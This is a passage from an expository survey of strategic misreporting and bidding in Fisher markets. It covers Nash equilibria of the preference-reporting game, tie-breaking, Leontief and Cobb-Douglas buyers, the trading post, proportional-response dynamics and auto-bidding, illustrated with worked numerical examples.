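When linear buyers report honestly, several allocations may clear the market, but each buyer gets the same utility in all of them. This no longer holds when reports are false. If both buyers in the running market report (1, 19), the prices are (1, 19) and both goods offer each buyer the same reported bang per buck. Any division that uses up both budgets then looks equally good to the organiser, but the buyers' true payoffs depend on which one is chosen. If buyer 1 gets all of good 1 and 9/19 of good 2, the payoffs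 are 11.42 and 5.26. If buyer 2 gets that bundle instead, they are 1.58 and 7.74. Good 1 is so cheap at these prices that both buyers truly want it, but there is only one unit.

Adsul and colleagues call a set of reports conflict-free if a single market-clearing allocation gives every buyer the highest true utility they could get from any market-clearing allocation. The reports above are not conflict-free because no market-clearing allocation gives buyer 1 a utility of 11.42 and buyer 2 a utility of 7.74.

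Every Nash equilibrium is conflict-free because, as we saw earlier, a buyer who loses out in a tie can break it with a slightly different report. For example, buyer 1 gets a utility of 11.41 by reporting (1.1, 18.9) instead of (1, 19), almost as much as under the best tie-break. To find such a report in general, we link each buyer to the goods with the highest bang per buck according to that buyer's report. A tie can affect a buyer only if these links form a closed loop through that buyer. The buyer can break a loop by slightly raising the reported weight on one of its goods, and can repeat this until no loops are left. This takes at most $m$ steps, and the buyer can make the utility lost in each step as small as they like. Any buyer who gets less than their best tie-break therefore has a profitable deviation.

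In an equilibrium, each good must also be a best buy for at least two buyers, according to their reports. Suppose good $j$ is a best buy only for buyer $i$. If buyer $i$ reports a slightly lower value for it, they still get the whole unit, its price drops by some $\delta$, and the other prices rise by a common factor. Buyer $i$ now has $\delta$ more to spend on the other goods, which cost $\delta$ more in total. Since buyer $i$ has less than all the money in the market, their share of those goods goes up. Honest reports are therefore not an equilibrium in the running market, where good 1 is a best buy only for buyer 1.

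### When everyone submits the same report

Adsul and colleagues prove that when all buyers submit the same report, the reports form a Nash equilibrium exactly when they are conflict-free. We have already seen that an equilibrium must be conflict-free. To show the converse, let $B = \sum_i B_i$ be the total money and scale the common report so that its entries add up to $B$. The report is then also the price vector $p$. Every good gives the same reported utility per unit of money, so any division in which each buyer's bundle costs exactly their budget clears the market. At these prices, buyer $k$ can get at most $w_k$, the highest true utility of any bundle that costs at most $B_k$ and contains at most one unit of each good. A conflict-free allocation gives every buyer $k$ utility $w_k$.

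Let buyer $k$ change their report, and let $p'$ be the new prices. The argument below is a slightly shortened version of the original.

1. If the prices have not changed, buyer $k$'s new bundle still costs $B_k$, so its utility is at most $w_k$.
2. If they have changed, at least one price has fallen, because prices add up to $B$ both times. The other buyers still report the weights $p_j$, so their reported bang per buck is $p_j/p'_j$. This is highest on goods whose prices fell, so they buy only goods that have become cheaper.
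3. At the old prices, the others' new bundles would therefore cost at least what they now pay, which is $B - B_k$.
4. All the goods together cost $B$ at the old prices. That leaves at most $B_k$ for buyer $k$'s new bundle, so its utility is again at most $w_k$.

When all the other buyers report $p$, buyer $k$ cannot get better terms from them than the prices $p$. Each buyer is then effectively a price-taker, although the prices need not reflect anyone's preferences.

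Buyers can therefore all misreport and still reach the honest outcome. Let $p^*$ be the competitive prices under true preferences, and suppose every buyer reports $p^*$ as their weights. The market clears at $p^*$, and the honest allocation is one of the possible allocations. It gives every buyer the best bundle they can afford at those prices, so the reports are conflict-free and form a Nash equilibrium with the competitive payoffs. In the running market, both buyers report equal weights, which hides their preferences completely, and each still gets their favourite good for 10. This requires the organiser to break the tie by choosing the honest allocation, a problem we return to later.

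The running market has many other equilibria. If both buyers report $(1, s)$, good 2 costs $s$ times as much as good 1. The reports are conflict-free as long as, by the buyers' true values, good 1 is at least as good a deal for buyer 1 and good 2 is at least as good a deal for buyer 2. This holds for $s$ from 0.3 to 10/3. The table shows some of these equilibria (calculations made for this reference).

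| Both buyers report | Prices | Buyer 1's payoff | Buyer 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 3), buyer 1's true weights | (15.38, 4.62) | 6.5 | 11.05 |
| (15, 5) | (15, 5) | 6.67 | 11 |
| (1, 1) | (10, 10) | 10 | 10 |
| (5, 15) | (5, 15) | 11 | 6.67 |
| (3, 10), buyer 2's true weights | (4.62, 15.38) | 11.05 | 6.5 |

In the last row, buyer 2 reports truthfully and cannot do better by lying, yet gets the lowest payoff of any equilibrium. Buyer 1 gets the highest by copying buyer 2's report. In the first row, the roles are reversed. Each buyer would like to be the one who copies, but if both try it, they get the payoffs of 3 from the start of this section.

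All of these equilibria are efficient. If a reallocation helped some buyer and hurt none, that buyer's new bundle would cost more than their budget at the equilibrium prices, and every other buyer's bundle would cost at least their budget. The bundles would then cost more than $B$ in total, but all the goods together cost only $B$.

These outcomes still differ from the competitive equilibrium. At prices (5, 15), buyer 1 can afford two units of good 1 and would ask for both if buyers reported their true demand, which would drive up the price. But only one unit exists, so buyer 1 buys it and spends the rest on good 2. This is a constrained competitive equilibrium, in which each buyer gets the best affordable bundle that contains no more than the total supply of any good. The idea is much older than the reporting game. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied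 two agents who misreport utilities to a bargaining procedure that divides goods between them. There too, every constrained competitive allocation with equal incomes is a Nash equilibrium outcome. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extended this to any number of agents with their own endowments, and proved that equilibria with identical linear reports always lead to constrained competitive allocations.

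The limit on supply matters only if a buyer wants all of a good. Adsul and colleagues note that a market has exactly one symmetric equilibrium (one in which all reports are the same) if and only if each good is a best buy for at least two buyers under honest reports. The market in the running example has a range of symmetric equilibria because each good is a best buy for only one buyer.

### Two buyers

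With two buyers, the symmetric equilibria are the only ones. Every good must be a best buy for both buyers according to their reports, so both buyers' reported weights are proportional to the prices and therefore to each other.

The equilibrium payoffs lie on a concave curve made of straight segments. In the running market it runs from (6.5, 11.05) through (10, 10) to (11.05, 6.5). To the right of (10, 10), buyer 1 gains 3 units of utility for every 10 that buyer 2 loses, because they are splitting good 2, which is worth 3 to buyer 1 and 10 to buyer 2. In a larger market, buyer 1 takes goods in descending order of the ratio $u_{1j}/u_{2j}$, buyer 2 takes them in ascending order, and they share at most one good. The curve has a segment for each good that they share in some equilibrium. The ends of the curve are the payoffs when both report buyer 1's true weights and when both report buyer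 2's, and blends of the two sets of weights give the points in between. Adsul and colleagues prove that every point on the curve is Pareto efficient.

Each point is also the competitive outcome of honest buyers with different budgets. Honest buyers would get the payoffs (11.05, 6.5) if buyer 1 had 17 units of money and buyer 2 had 3, instead of 10 each (calculation made for this reference). By getting both reports to match buyer 2's true weights, buyer 1 in effect takes 7 of buyer 2's 10 units of money.

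Adsul and colleagues also give an example with three goods, budgets (7, 3) and true weights (6, 2, 2) and (0.5, 2.5, 7). Honest reports give payoffs (8, 7). The equilibria range from (7, 8.25), where both report buyer 1's weights, to (9.14, 3), where both report buyer 2's. The first has a total utility of 15.25, slightly more than the honest 15, so misreporting can raise the total. In the running market, misreporting can only lower it, from 20 to as little as 17.55. With enough goods, several price vectors can lead to the same payoffs, which gives sellers a reason to reward buyers for choosing a particular one.

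Adsul and colleagues show that, whichever Nash equilibrium the buyers start from, a mediator can't make both of them better off. The mediator announces a lottery over pairs of reports, draws one pair and privately tells each buyer what to report. The lottery is a correlated equilibrium if neither buyer gains by disobeying. Whatever the reports, some division along the ordered list of goods is at least as good for both buyers as the actual allocation. The payoffs from these divisions form a curve, and the payoffs on or below it form a convex set, so averaging over a lottery never leads above the curve. For example, if a mediator flipped a coin between the first and last rows of the table, each buyer would expect 8.775, which is fairer than either row but worse than the 10 that both get by reporting equal weights (calculation made for this reference).

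These results depend on the buyers being limited to linear reports. *Existence of Equilibrium for Walrasian Endowment Games* (Safra, 1983) describes a result by Leonid Hurwicz for two traders who exchange two goods and can misstate their preferences more freely. A trader's offer curve shows what they would choose to trade at each price. The Nash equilibria fill the whole lens-shaped region between the two true offer curves, including allocations far from the competitive one.

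### A third buyer

With three buyers, equilibria can be inefficient even if all reports are linear. Adsul and colleagues consider two goods and budgets of (50, 100, 50). Buyers 1 and 3 have true weights (2, 3), and buyer 2 has (4, 9). If all three report (2, 3), the prices are (80, 120). Buyer 2 spends everything on good 2 and gets a utility of 7.5, and the other two get 1.25 each.

There is another equilibrium in which buyer 1 reports (2, 0.1), buyer 3 reports (0.1, 3) and buyer 2 still reports (2, 3). The prices are again (80, 120), and buyers 1 and 3 still get 1.25, but buyer 2 gets only 6.75. According to their reports, buyer 1 wants almost only good 1 and buyer 3 almost only good 2. Each spends all 50 units on that good however buyer 2 moves the prices. If buyer 2 spends $x$ on good 1, their payoff is

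$$\frac{4x}{50+x} + \frac{9(100-x)}{150-x}.$$

This peaks at $x = 30$, where it equals 1.5 + 5.25 = 6.75. The paper's appendix mistakenly gives 7.5. Spending more on good 2 would raise its price too much for buyer 2 to gain. Buyers 1 and 3 have no reason to change their reports either. If one of them moves money between the goods, buyer 2's report makes buyer 2 move the same amount the other way, so prices don't change, and at those prices both goods give buyers 1 and 3 the same true value for money.

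Buyer 2 would gain by trading their 3/8 of good 1 to buyer 3 for 1/4 of good 2. Buyer 3 would be no worse off, and buyer 2 would get back to 7.5 (calculation made for this reference). This trade can't happen in the reporting game, because buyer 3's report doesn't show that they would accept it.

In this example, one buyer's report fixes the prices for the others. Adsul and colleagues also prove a third necessary condition for an equilibrium: every buyer must get some of a good that truly gives them the highest bang per buck. A similar market shows that the three conditions together are not sufficient. It has the same budgets, and its true weights are (2, 0.1), (4, 9) and (0.1, 2). Honest reports meet all three conditions, since they leave no tie, each good is a best buy for two buyers, and everyone buys only goods that truly give them the highest bang per buck. Yet buyer 2 can raise their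 payoff from 6.5 to 6.75 by reporting (2, 3). A full description of the equilibria for three or more buyers seems hard to find, even with linear utilities.

### Who breaks the ties?

The equilibria with identical reports need an organiser who resolves ties in favour of the buyers' real preferences. Adsul and colleagues assume this by choosing the market-clearing allocation with the highest product of true utilities. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta (2016), in *Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents*, include a similar rule in the game: if all buyers truly prefer one market-clearing allocation, the organiser picks it. Brânzei and colleagues, in their paper on the Fisher market game, object that this is "somewhat artificial". Real organisers collect reports because they don't know the buyers' true preferences.

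The tie-breaking rule affects whether an equilibrium exists. If the organiser instead splits tied goods in proportion to budgets, the running market has no Nash equilibrium in which buyers choose definite reports. Any such equilibrium would need identical reports, which would give each buyer half of everything, worth 6.5, and at least one buyer could always get more by breaking the tie (derived for this reference). *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (2023) proves a similar result for a game built on automated first-price auctions. Whichever tie-breaking rule applies, every equilibrium in definite strategies gives each player the best payoff that any such rule would give them. A poor rule can therefore remove equilibria, but it can't lower buyers' payoffs in those that remain.

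The organiser doesn't need to know the buyers' true preferences if the buyers help break ties. In the game that Kıbrıs studies, following Sobel, each agent submits a proposed allocation along with a utility function. The organiser averages the proposals and uses the average if it is one of the tied solutions. Otherwise, the organiser uses a fixed solution. The same procedure works in the reporting game. If all buyers submit the same conflict-free report and propose the same conflict-free allocation, nobody can gain by deviating, because the four steps above limit the deviator's utility in every market-clearing allocation, however the organiser chooses among them. But the buyers have to agree on a proposal beforehand, and the game doesn't specify how.

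Buyers can also avoid ties with reports that are almost, but not exactly, an equilibrium. Suppose buyer 1 reports (1.01, 1) and buyer 2 reports (1, 1.01). The only allocation that clears the market gives each buyer their favourite good, for a payoff of 10, and neither can gain more than 0.015 by changing their report. A small gap between the two reports supports the payoffs in every other row of the table in the same way (calculations made for this reference). The objection therefore undermines the exact equilibria but has little effect on the predicted payoffs.

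### Leontief buyers

For Leontief buyers, Brânzei and colleagues find an equilibrium in which everyone reports needing all goods in equal amounts. It doesn't depend on any tie-break, and it holds for any number of buyers, whatever they really need.

Their proof merges all the other buyers into one, but we can also see the result directly from the prices. A buyer with a uniform report buys the same amount of every good. One unit of everything costs $\sum_j p_j$, which always equals the total money $B$, so this buyer gets the fraction $B_i/B$ of every good at any prices. If everyone except buyer $k$ reports uniformly, they take at least $1 - B_k/B$ of each good between them. Buyer $k$ can't get more than the remaining $B_k/B$ of any good, whatever they report, and a uniform report secures exactly that. Buyer $k$'s true utility is then

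$$\frac{B_k/B}{\max_j u_{kj}},$$

where $u_{kj}$ is the amount of good $j$ needed per unit of utility.

Suppose two buyers have equal budgets, and buyer 1 needs the goods in amounts (2/3, 1/3) and buyer 2 in amounts (1/3, 2/3). Honest reports give each buyer exactly what they need for a utility of 1, with nothing left over. But buyer 1 can raise their own utility to 9/8 by reporting (3/4, 1/2), which lowers buyer 2's to 3/4. If both report needing the two goods equally, each gets half of each good and a utility of 3/4. Each then holds a quarter of a unit of one good that they can't use and the other buyer needs (calculations made for this reference).

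The buyers are in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would be better off if they could commit to reporting honestly. Brânzei and colleagues prove that a buyer facing a single rival can guarantee the payoff in the formula by submitting a uniform report, and that no two-buyer equilibrium gives either buyer more. Every equilibrium in this example therefore gives each buyer 3/4. In a linear market with two buyers, one of them can do better than in the honest outcome, but two Leontief buyers can at best match it.

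### Cobb-Douglas buyers

A Cobb-Douglas buyer's reported weights are the shares of the budget that the buyer spends on each good. Since prices and quantities follow from a formula, ties don't arise as long as somebody reports interest in each good. Moving reported weight between goods stops paying when

$$\frac{u_{ij}\,(1 - x_{ij})}{s_{ij}}$$

is the same for every good $j$ on which buyer $i$ spends money. Here $u_{ij}$ is the true weight, $s_{ij}$ the reported one and $x_{ij}$ the share of the good that buyer $i$ gets. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the running market, with true weights (10/13, 3/13) and (3/13, 10/13), this gives an equilibrium in which buyer 1 reports about (0.65, 0.35) instead of (0.77, 0.23), and buyer 2 does the reverse. The prices stay at (10, 10). Each buyer understates their taste for their favourite good in order to buy it more cheaply, but the two lies cancel out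 in the prices. Both just end up with a worse mix of goods and about 3.5% less utility than under honesty (calculations made for this reference).

To show that an equilibrium always exists, Brânzei and colleagues must handle a jump in the payoffs. Suppose two buyers with equal budgets report weights of 0.001 and 0.002 on a good. They get a third and two thirds of it, and would get the same shares if both weights were a thousand times smaller. But if both weights are zero, nobody gets any. Standard existence theorems require payoffs without such jumps.

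Philip Reny proved in 1999 that some games whose payoffs jump also have an equilibrium in which no player randomizes. His theorem requires each buyer's possible reports to form a closed, bounded and convex set. Each buyer's payoff must also be quasi-concave in their own report, which means that the reports worth at least a given amount always form a convex set. Finally, the game must be better-reply secure. This means that whenever a sequence of reports and the resulting payoffs both converge, and the limiting reports are not an equilibrium, some buyer has a report that guarantees them strictly more than their limiting payoff, even if the others' reports differ slightly from the limit.

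For Cobb-Douglas buyers, the only difficulty in proving that an equilibrium exists arises at limits where all the reported weights on some good go to zero. If at least two buyers want the good, one of them gets at most half of it along the sequence. That buyer can move a small amount $\delta$ of their reported weight to the good and get nearly the whole unit, since the others have almost no weight on it. When $\delta$ is small, the buyer loses very little of the other goods, so they are better off, and small changes in the others' reports don't undo the gain. The game is therefore better-reply secure, and an equilibrium exists.

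If only one buyer wants a good, the argument fails and an equilibrium may not exist. That buyer can always gain by lowering a positive report, but a report of zero loses the good, so they have no best report. Other buyers have no reason to report interest in the good, since a Cobb-Douglas buyer spends part of their budget on every good they claim to want.

Linear buyers can feign interest in a good at no loss to themselves. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta give an example with two buyers who have one unit of money each. Buyer 1 wants only good 1, and buyer 2 values both goods at 0.5. If buyer 1 is honest, buyer 2 can keep understating their interest in good 2 and raise their payoff from 0.5 towards 0.75, but never reach it. However, if both buyers report equal weights and the organiser breaks the tie according to their true preferences, buyer 1 gets good 1, buyer 2 gets good 2 and neither can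 gain by deviating. Buyer 1's false report keeps up the price of good 2, which buyer 1 doesn't want and never has to buy (calculations made for this reference).

### Other CES utilities

Linear, Leontief and Cobb-Douglas utilities are only three cases of the CES family. Brânzei and colleagues asked in 2014 whether the reporting game has an equilibrium in which no buyer randomizes for every value of $\rho$, and the question still appears to be open. For values strictly between 0 and 1, only one allocation clears the market as long as somebody claims to want each good, so ties are not a problem, but no explicit formula gives this allocation. A new report changes the prices, and the other buyers' spending changes in response, so it is hard to tell whether a buyer's payoff has the shape that Reny's theorem requires. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta proved in 2016 that an equilibrium exists for the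 whole CES family when at least two buyers want each good, but their result is for the trading post, where one buyer's deviation leaves the other buyers' spending unchanged.

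## Bidding money directly on each good

The trading post has no organiser who collects preferences. Each buyer $i$ splits the budget $B_i$ into bids $b_{ij}$, one for each good. The price of a good is the sum of the bids on it, and each buyer receives the share of the good that matches their share of the money:

$$p_j = \sum_i b_{ij}, \qquad x_{ij} = \frac{b_{ij}}{p_j}.$$

If nobody bids on a good, nobody gets any of it. Every other good sells out, and buyers spend their whole budgets because leftover money is worthless to them. Two of the three conditions for a competitive equilibrium therefore hold however the buyers bid. The third, that each buyer gets the best bundle they can afford at the resulting prices, can fail.

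Shapley and Shubik (1977), in *Trade Using One Commodity as a Means of Payment*, introduced the game for economies in which people trade goods and one of the goods serves as money. Economists who study lobbying use a variant called the Tullock contest, and network engineers use a close relative called the Kelly mechanism. In *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026), each agent in the Kelly mechanism chooses a sum of money to pay and gets a share of a single resource in proportion to that payment. These agents have no fixed budget and care about the money they keep.

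In 2005, Feldman, Lai and Zhang's *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters* introduced fixed budgets to this kind of bidding, to divide shared computers among researchers. Each user splits a budget across the machines and gets a share of each machine in proportion to their bid on it. Users value the machines differently because, for example, some programs need a fast processor and others need memory. Utilities are linear, so this is a linear Fisher market in which users submit bids instead of reporting their utilities.

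### How a strategic bidder splits the budget

Suppose the other buyers bid a total of $y_j$ on good $j$. Buyer $i$ then gets the share $b_{ij}/(b_{ij}+y_j)$, and one more unit of money on the good raises a linear buyer's utility at the rate

$$\frac{u_{ij}\, y_j}{p_j^2} = \frac{u_{ij}}{p_j}\,(1 - x_{ij}),$$

because the others' share $y_j/p_j$ equals $1 - x_{ij}$. At the best split, this rate is the same for every good that the buyer bids on and no higher for any other good. A price-taker would equalise only the bang per buck, $u_{ij}/p_j$. The factor $1 - x_{ij}$ appears because extra money also raises the price of the share that the buyer already holds. For a buyer who holds three quarters of a good, the next unit of money is worth only a quarter of what the price suggests.

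Feldman and colleagues solve this condition for the bids:

$$b_{ij} = \frac{\sqrt{u_{ij}\, y_j}}{\sum_k \sqrt{u_{ik}\, y_k}}\Big(B_i + \sum_k y_k\Big) - y_j.$$

The sums cover only the goods that the buyer bids on. To find these, the buyer ranks the goods by $u_{ij}/y_j$ and works down the list as long as the formula gives non-negative bids. Plaut (2019), in *Optimal Nash Equilibria for Bandwidth Allocation*, points out that the buyer needs to know only the total that the others bid on each good, and that nobody has to compute prices centrally.

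Feldman and colleagues also simulated users who repeatedly apply this formula to 100 machines, starting from bids proportional to their weights. Utilities settled within five rounds. A cruder rule, which moves a small fixed sum from the good with the lowest marginal value to the one with the highest, took 25 to 90 rounds. *Learning in Proportional Allocation Auctions Games* (2026) likewise finds that best responses converge fastest in simulations of repeated bidding for a single resource. It also warns that bids may never settle if agents follow different rules.

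### Why both buyers lose in the running market

In the running market, suppose buyer 1 bids $b$ on good 1 and $10 - b$ on good 2, and buyer 2 does the reverse. Both prices are then 10, and buyer 1's condition is

$$\frac{10}{10}\Big(1 - \frac{b}{10}\Big) = \frac{3}{10}\cdot\frac{b}{10},$$

which gives $b = 100/13$, or about 7.69. Each buyer gets 10/13 of their favourite good and 3/13 of the other, for a payoff of 8.38 instead of the competitive 10 (calculations made for this reference). Feldman and colleagues' analysis of two buyers with mirror-image tastes implies that the market has no other equilibrium.

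The prices (10, 10) are the competitive ones. At these prices buyer 1 gets 1 unit of utility per unit of money from good 1 and only 0.3 from good 2, yet bids 2.31 on good 2. The reason is that buyer 1 already holds 77% of good 1, so bidding more on it would add utility at a rate of only 0.23, the same as the rate on good 2 (0.3 times 0.77). If buyer 1 moved the whole budget to good 1, where buyer 2 bids 2.31, buyer 1 would get 81% of the good and a payoff of 8.13, which is less than before (calculations made for this reference).

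Each buyer's bid on the other's favourite good makes that good more expensive for the other. The two effects cancel out in the prices, but each buyer ends up with 3/13 of the good the other prefers. Swapping these shares afterwards would bring both payoffs back to 10. But each buyer would gain by breaking a promise to bid only on their own favourite. If buyer 2 bid all 10 units on good 2, buyer 1 could get all of good 1 with a bid of 1 and spend the other 9 on good 2, for a payoff of 11.42. Smaller bids on good 1 would bring the payoff arbitrarily close to 11.5 (calculations made for this reference).

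Feldman and colleagues find that lopsided equilibria appear when each buyer puts more than about 85% of their total weight on their favourite good; in the running market, each puts 77% there. With weights of (10, 1) and (1, 10) and the same budgets, each buyer gets a payoff of 9.18 in the symmetric equilibrium. In another equilibrium, buyer 1 bids 4.11 on good 1 and 5.89 on good 2, while buyer 2 bids 0.07 and 9.93. Buyer 1 gets almost all of good 1 and 37% of good 2, for a payoff of 10.21, and buyer 2 gets only 6.29. A third equilibrium reverses the roles (calculations made for this reference). Good 1 has a low price in the lopsided case, but buyer 2 values it so little that a larger bid on it would not raise their payoff.

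### When no equilibrium exists

Feldman and colleagues prove that, with linear utilities, an equilibrium exists whenever at least two buyers want each good. The condition matters because a sole bidder gets the whole good however little they bid. In the earlier market, where buyer 1 wants only good 1 and buyer 2 wants both goods, buyer 2 does better the less they bid on good 2 but loses it by bidding nothing, so they have no best bid. Buyer 1 could feign interest in good 2 at no cost in the reporting game, but doing so in the trading post would take money that could have gone to good 1. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta mention the simplest remedy, which is to discard a good that only one buyer wants or give it away.

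Each extra unit of money a buyer bids on a good adds less to their share than the last, so a buyer who randomises would do better to bid the average of their random bids. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta prove that with linear utilities, no buyer randomises in any equilibrium of the trading post.

Their existence result for CES utilities covers every finite $\rho$ but not the Leontief limit, where an equilibrium can fail to exist even if both buyers need both goods. In their example, two buyers each have one unit of money. Buyer 1 needs the goods in equal amounts, and buyer 2 needs them in amounts (0.9, 0.1). In any equilibrium buyer 1 must hold the same share of both goods, which requires the two buyers to make identical bids. Each then holds half of everything, so buyer 2 has far more of good 2 than they can use and moves money to good 1. Buyer 1 does the same to keep equal shares of the two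 goods. The bids on good 2 shrink towards zero, but if both bids are zero, neither buyer gets any of good 2, so that is not an equilibrium either.

This market has a competitive equilibrium in which the price of good 2 is zero. The trading post can't allocate good 2 at that price, because a good with no bids goes to nobody. Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta prove that a Leontief market has a trading-post equilibrium exactly when all its competitive prices are positive. They ensure that the other markets also have an equilibrium by setting a minimum bid, which can be as small as the designer likes. Plaut, who studied buyers competing for capacity on network links, uses a special extra bid instead.

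### Bids compared with reports

For Cobb-Douglas buyers, bidding and reporting are the same game. A report of $s_{ij}$ commits the buyer to spending $s_{ij}B_i$ on good $j$. In Brânzei and colleagues' formula, the buyer's share of the good is proportional to this spending, as in the trading post. Results for one game, including the proof that an equilibrium exists, therefore carry over to the other. In the Cobb-Douglas version of the running market, the false reports (0.65, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.65) mean that each buyer bids 6.5 on one good and 3.5 on the other.

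We can also treat the trading post as a reporting game in which the organiser accepts only Cobb-Douglas reports, whatever the buyers' real tastes. A linear report differs because the organiser moves the buyer's money between goods when prices change. Adsul and colleagues note that it is unclear whether trading post bids correspond to false linear reports.

Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta contrast the trading post with the reporting game in two ways. When a buyer deviates in the trading post, the other buyers' spending stays the same, while a new report in the reporting game can change everyone's spending. A trading-post bidder can also change the price of a good only by moving money onto it or off it, whereas a buyer in the reporting game can keep a good's price up without buying any of it.

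This second difference matters in the running market. Equal reports support the competitive payoffs there only because each buyer can keep up the price of a good by feigning interest in it, without having to buy any. In the trading post, buyer 1 can keep up the price of good 2 only by buying some of it, so the competitive outcome cannot be reached.

Brânzei, Gkatzelis and Mehta take the first difference, that the others' spending stays fixed, as a limit on the damage a deviator can do. This is a good description of Leontief markets, where the reporting game has much worse equilibria (see the section on welfare), but it doesn't hold in every market. Starting from the competitive outcome of the running market, a lone deviator gains more by bidding (up to 11.5) than by misreporting (up to 11.05). Under honest reports, buyer 2 would start buying good 1 once it became cheap enough, but under fixed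 bids, buyer 2's money stays on good 2 even when good 1 is almost free (comparison made for this reference). Buyers in the trading post therefore have to protect themselves in advance by bidding on goods they don't much want, which causes the loss from 10 to 8.38.

### Buyers who follow a simple rule

Bidders need not act strategically. Under a rule called proportional response, each buyer divides next round's budget among the goods in proportion to the utility each good gave them this round. Fang Wu and Li Zhang proposed it in 2007 for file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent, and Zhang later proved that it always leads to the competitive equilibrium in linear Fisher markets. *On Stability and Learning of Competitive Equilibrium in Generalized Fisher Market Models* (2025) similarly uses the trading post to let price-takers find the competitive outcome by adjusting their bids each round.

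If both buyers in the running market start from the strategic bids of 7.69 and 2.31 and follow the rule, each raises the bid on their favourite good to 9.17, then 9.74, then 9.92. Each buyer's payoff climbs from 8.38 towards 10 (calculations made for this reference). They end up better off than if both had bid strategically, although either could now gain by breaking the rule.

*Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets* (2025) extends proportional response beyond linear utilities by having each buyer bid on each good in proportion to the quantity they received times its marginal utility. *Fisher Meets Lindahl* (2025) pairs the Fisher market with a Lindahl market, where people pay individual prices for shared goods, and shows that proportional response in the Fisher market amounts to a simple best response in the Lindahl market. This makes the rule less arbitrary, but it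 doesn't show that following it is in a Fisher buyer's interest.

### Splitting a budget among sellers

Advertisers who use several platforms decide how much money to give each one and leave the individual auctions to software. Juncheng Li and Pingzhong Tang model this in *Proportional Dynamics in Linear Fisher Markets with Auto-bidding*. In each round, every buyer divides their budget among the sellers in proportion to the utility each seller provided in the previous round. Each seller then auctions all its items at once, and each item goes to the highest bidder at the price they bid. The seller supplies a program, called an auto-bidder, that bids for each buyer. It multiplies the buyer's value for every item by a single number, chosen so that the buyer spends exactly the money they gave that seller.

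When these multipliers are mutually consistent, the auctions are in a pacing equilibrium, which has the same prices and allocation as a competitive equilibrium of the market for that seller's items alone. If every seller has one item, the model reduces to the trading post with proportional response.

Li and Tang prove that the process converges to the competitive equilibrium of the whole market. Let $B_i(k,t)$ be the money that buyer $i$ gives seller $k$ in round $t$, and $B_i(k,*)$ the amount at the competitive equilibrium. They track the distance

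$$\Phi(t) = \sum_{i,k} B_i(k,*)\,\log\frac{B_i(k,*)}{B_i(k,t)}.$$

Each round reduces $\Phi$ by at least the gap between the highest possible value of $\sum_i B_i \log u_i$ and its value in that round. Since $\Phi$ never falls below zero, the gaps over $T$ rounds add up to at most $\Phi(1)$, so the average gap is at most $\Phi(1)/T$.

The proof assumes that the auto-bidders reach a pacing equilibrium in every round. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) gives some support for this. It studies a rule that Borgs and colleagues proposed in 2007. A bidder lowers the multiplier after overspending and raises it after underspending, and small random changes to the values keep the process stable. The rule converges to an approximate equilibrium in first-price auctions and in other mechanisms where payments rise fast enough when all bids go up together.

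Li and Tang then ask what a buyer gains by abandoning the proportional rule while everyone else's budgets stay fixed. The rule comes to rest when the buyer gets the same utility per unit of money from every seller, and they prove that this split gives the buyer at least half of the best possible utility. Let $u_i$ be the buyer's utility under the rule, and compare it with any other split:

1. Sellers who now receive no more money than before provide no more utility than before, so together they provide at most $u_i$.
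2. Sellers who now receive more money provide no more utility per unit of money than before, which was $u_i/B_i$. The buyer has only $B_i$ to spend, so these sellers also provide at most $u_i$.

The total is at most $2u_i$. Like the bound of 2 on the incentive ratio, this allows gains large enough to matter to an advertiser. Li and Tang therefore also argue that the best split is hard to find in practice. A buyer's payoff can have several peaks, kinks and flat stretches, and the buyer can learn its shape only by trying one split after another while the other buyers may be changing theirs.

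Their example has two identical sellers with two items each. Buyer 1 values each seller's items at (2, 1) and gives each seller 2 units of money. Buyer 2 values them at (1, 2). If buyer 2 gives a seller any amount from 1 to 4 units, the payoff from that seller is 2, because extra money only raises the price of an item that buyer 2 already gets in full.

Suppose buyer 2 has 6 units of money. Under the proportional rule, the buyer ends up giving each seller 3, for a total payoff of 4. Moving up to 1 unit from one seller to the other does not change the payoff, so a buyer who experiments with small changes would see no reason to continue. Moving 2 units raises the payoff to 4.14, but moving 2.5 lowers it to 3.4. If buyer 2 instead has 8 units and gives each seller 4, any small shift raises the payoff, and a split of 1 and 7 raises it from 4 to 4.33 (calculations made for this reference). The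 practical argument is therefore sound for the exact optimum but weaker for gains in general.

It fails when each seller has a single item. The payoff then has no separate peaks, and a buyer can use their own bid and share to work out the others' total bid. In the running market, a buyer who bids 7.69 and receives 10/13 of the good knows that the others bid 2.31 in total.

Sellers are more likely to deviate. Advertising platforms commonly boost some buyers' bids when ranking them, without charging for the boost, and a seller can use such boosts to allocate its items however it likes. If buyers follow the proportional rule, a seller can attract their money by choosing whom to serve. Li and Tang prove that a seller who deviates alone from the competitive equilibrium can multiply its revenue by at most 5, and that a profitable deviation is easy to find because the seller needs to know little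 more than the buyers' budgets.

Suppose each good in the running market has its own seller. At the competitive equilibrium, buyer 1 gets nothing from seller 2, so seller 1 can give buyer 1 a tiny share of good 1 and still receive all of buyer 1's money under the proportional rule. The rest of good 1 goes to buyer 2, who responds by moving 2.31 units of money to seller 1, raising seller 1's revenue from 10 to nearly 12.31. Li and Tang prove that the game between sellers has exactly one equilibrium in definite allocations. In this market's equilibrium, each seller splits its good evenly between the buyers. Each seller's revenue is then 10 again, and each buyer's payoff falls from 10 to 6.5 (calculations made for this reference).

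## Buyers who keep money back

So far, buyers have gained nothing by hiding part of their budget, because leftover money was worthless to them. Mehta and colleagues point out that the model already assumes sellers value money, and they extend this assumption to buyers, who can save leftover money for later.

In their money-withholding game, buyer $i$ chooses an amount $s_i$ between 0 and $B_i$ to bring to the market. The organiser computes the competitive equilibrium from the buyers' true preferences, with $s_i$ in place of $B_i$. Buyer $i$'s payoff is the utility from goods plus the cash kept:

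$$T_i(s) = u_i(x_i(s)) + B_i - s_i.$$

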